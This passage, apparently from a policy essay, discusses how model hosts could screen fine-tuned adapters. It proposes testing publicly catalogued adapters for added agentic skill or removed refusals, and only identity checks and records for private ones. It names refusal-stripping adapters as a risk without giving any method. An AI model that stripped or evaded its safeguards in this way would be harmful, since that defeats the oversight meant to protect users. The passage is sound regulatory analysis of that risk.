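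The cost and the privacy problem both shrink if the duty depends on what the customer does with the adapter. Fireworks AI keeps uploaded models private by default, but customers can publish them in a catalogue, where anyone with an account can deploy them. Before an adapter enters such a catalogue, a host could test whether it adds agentic skill or removes refusals. The publisher has chosen to share the file, and one test would cover every later user. For private adapters, a regulator might ask hosts only to verify the customer and keep a record for investigators of which adapter ran on which base model. A dangerous private agent would then go undetected until someone complained, but hosts would not have to read everything their customers write.
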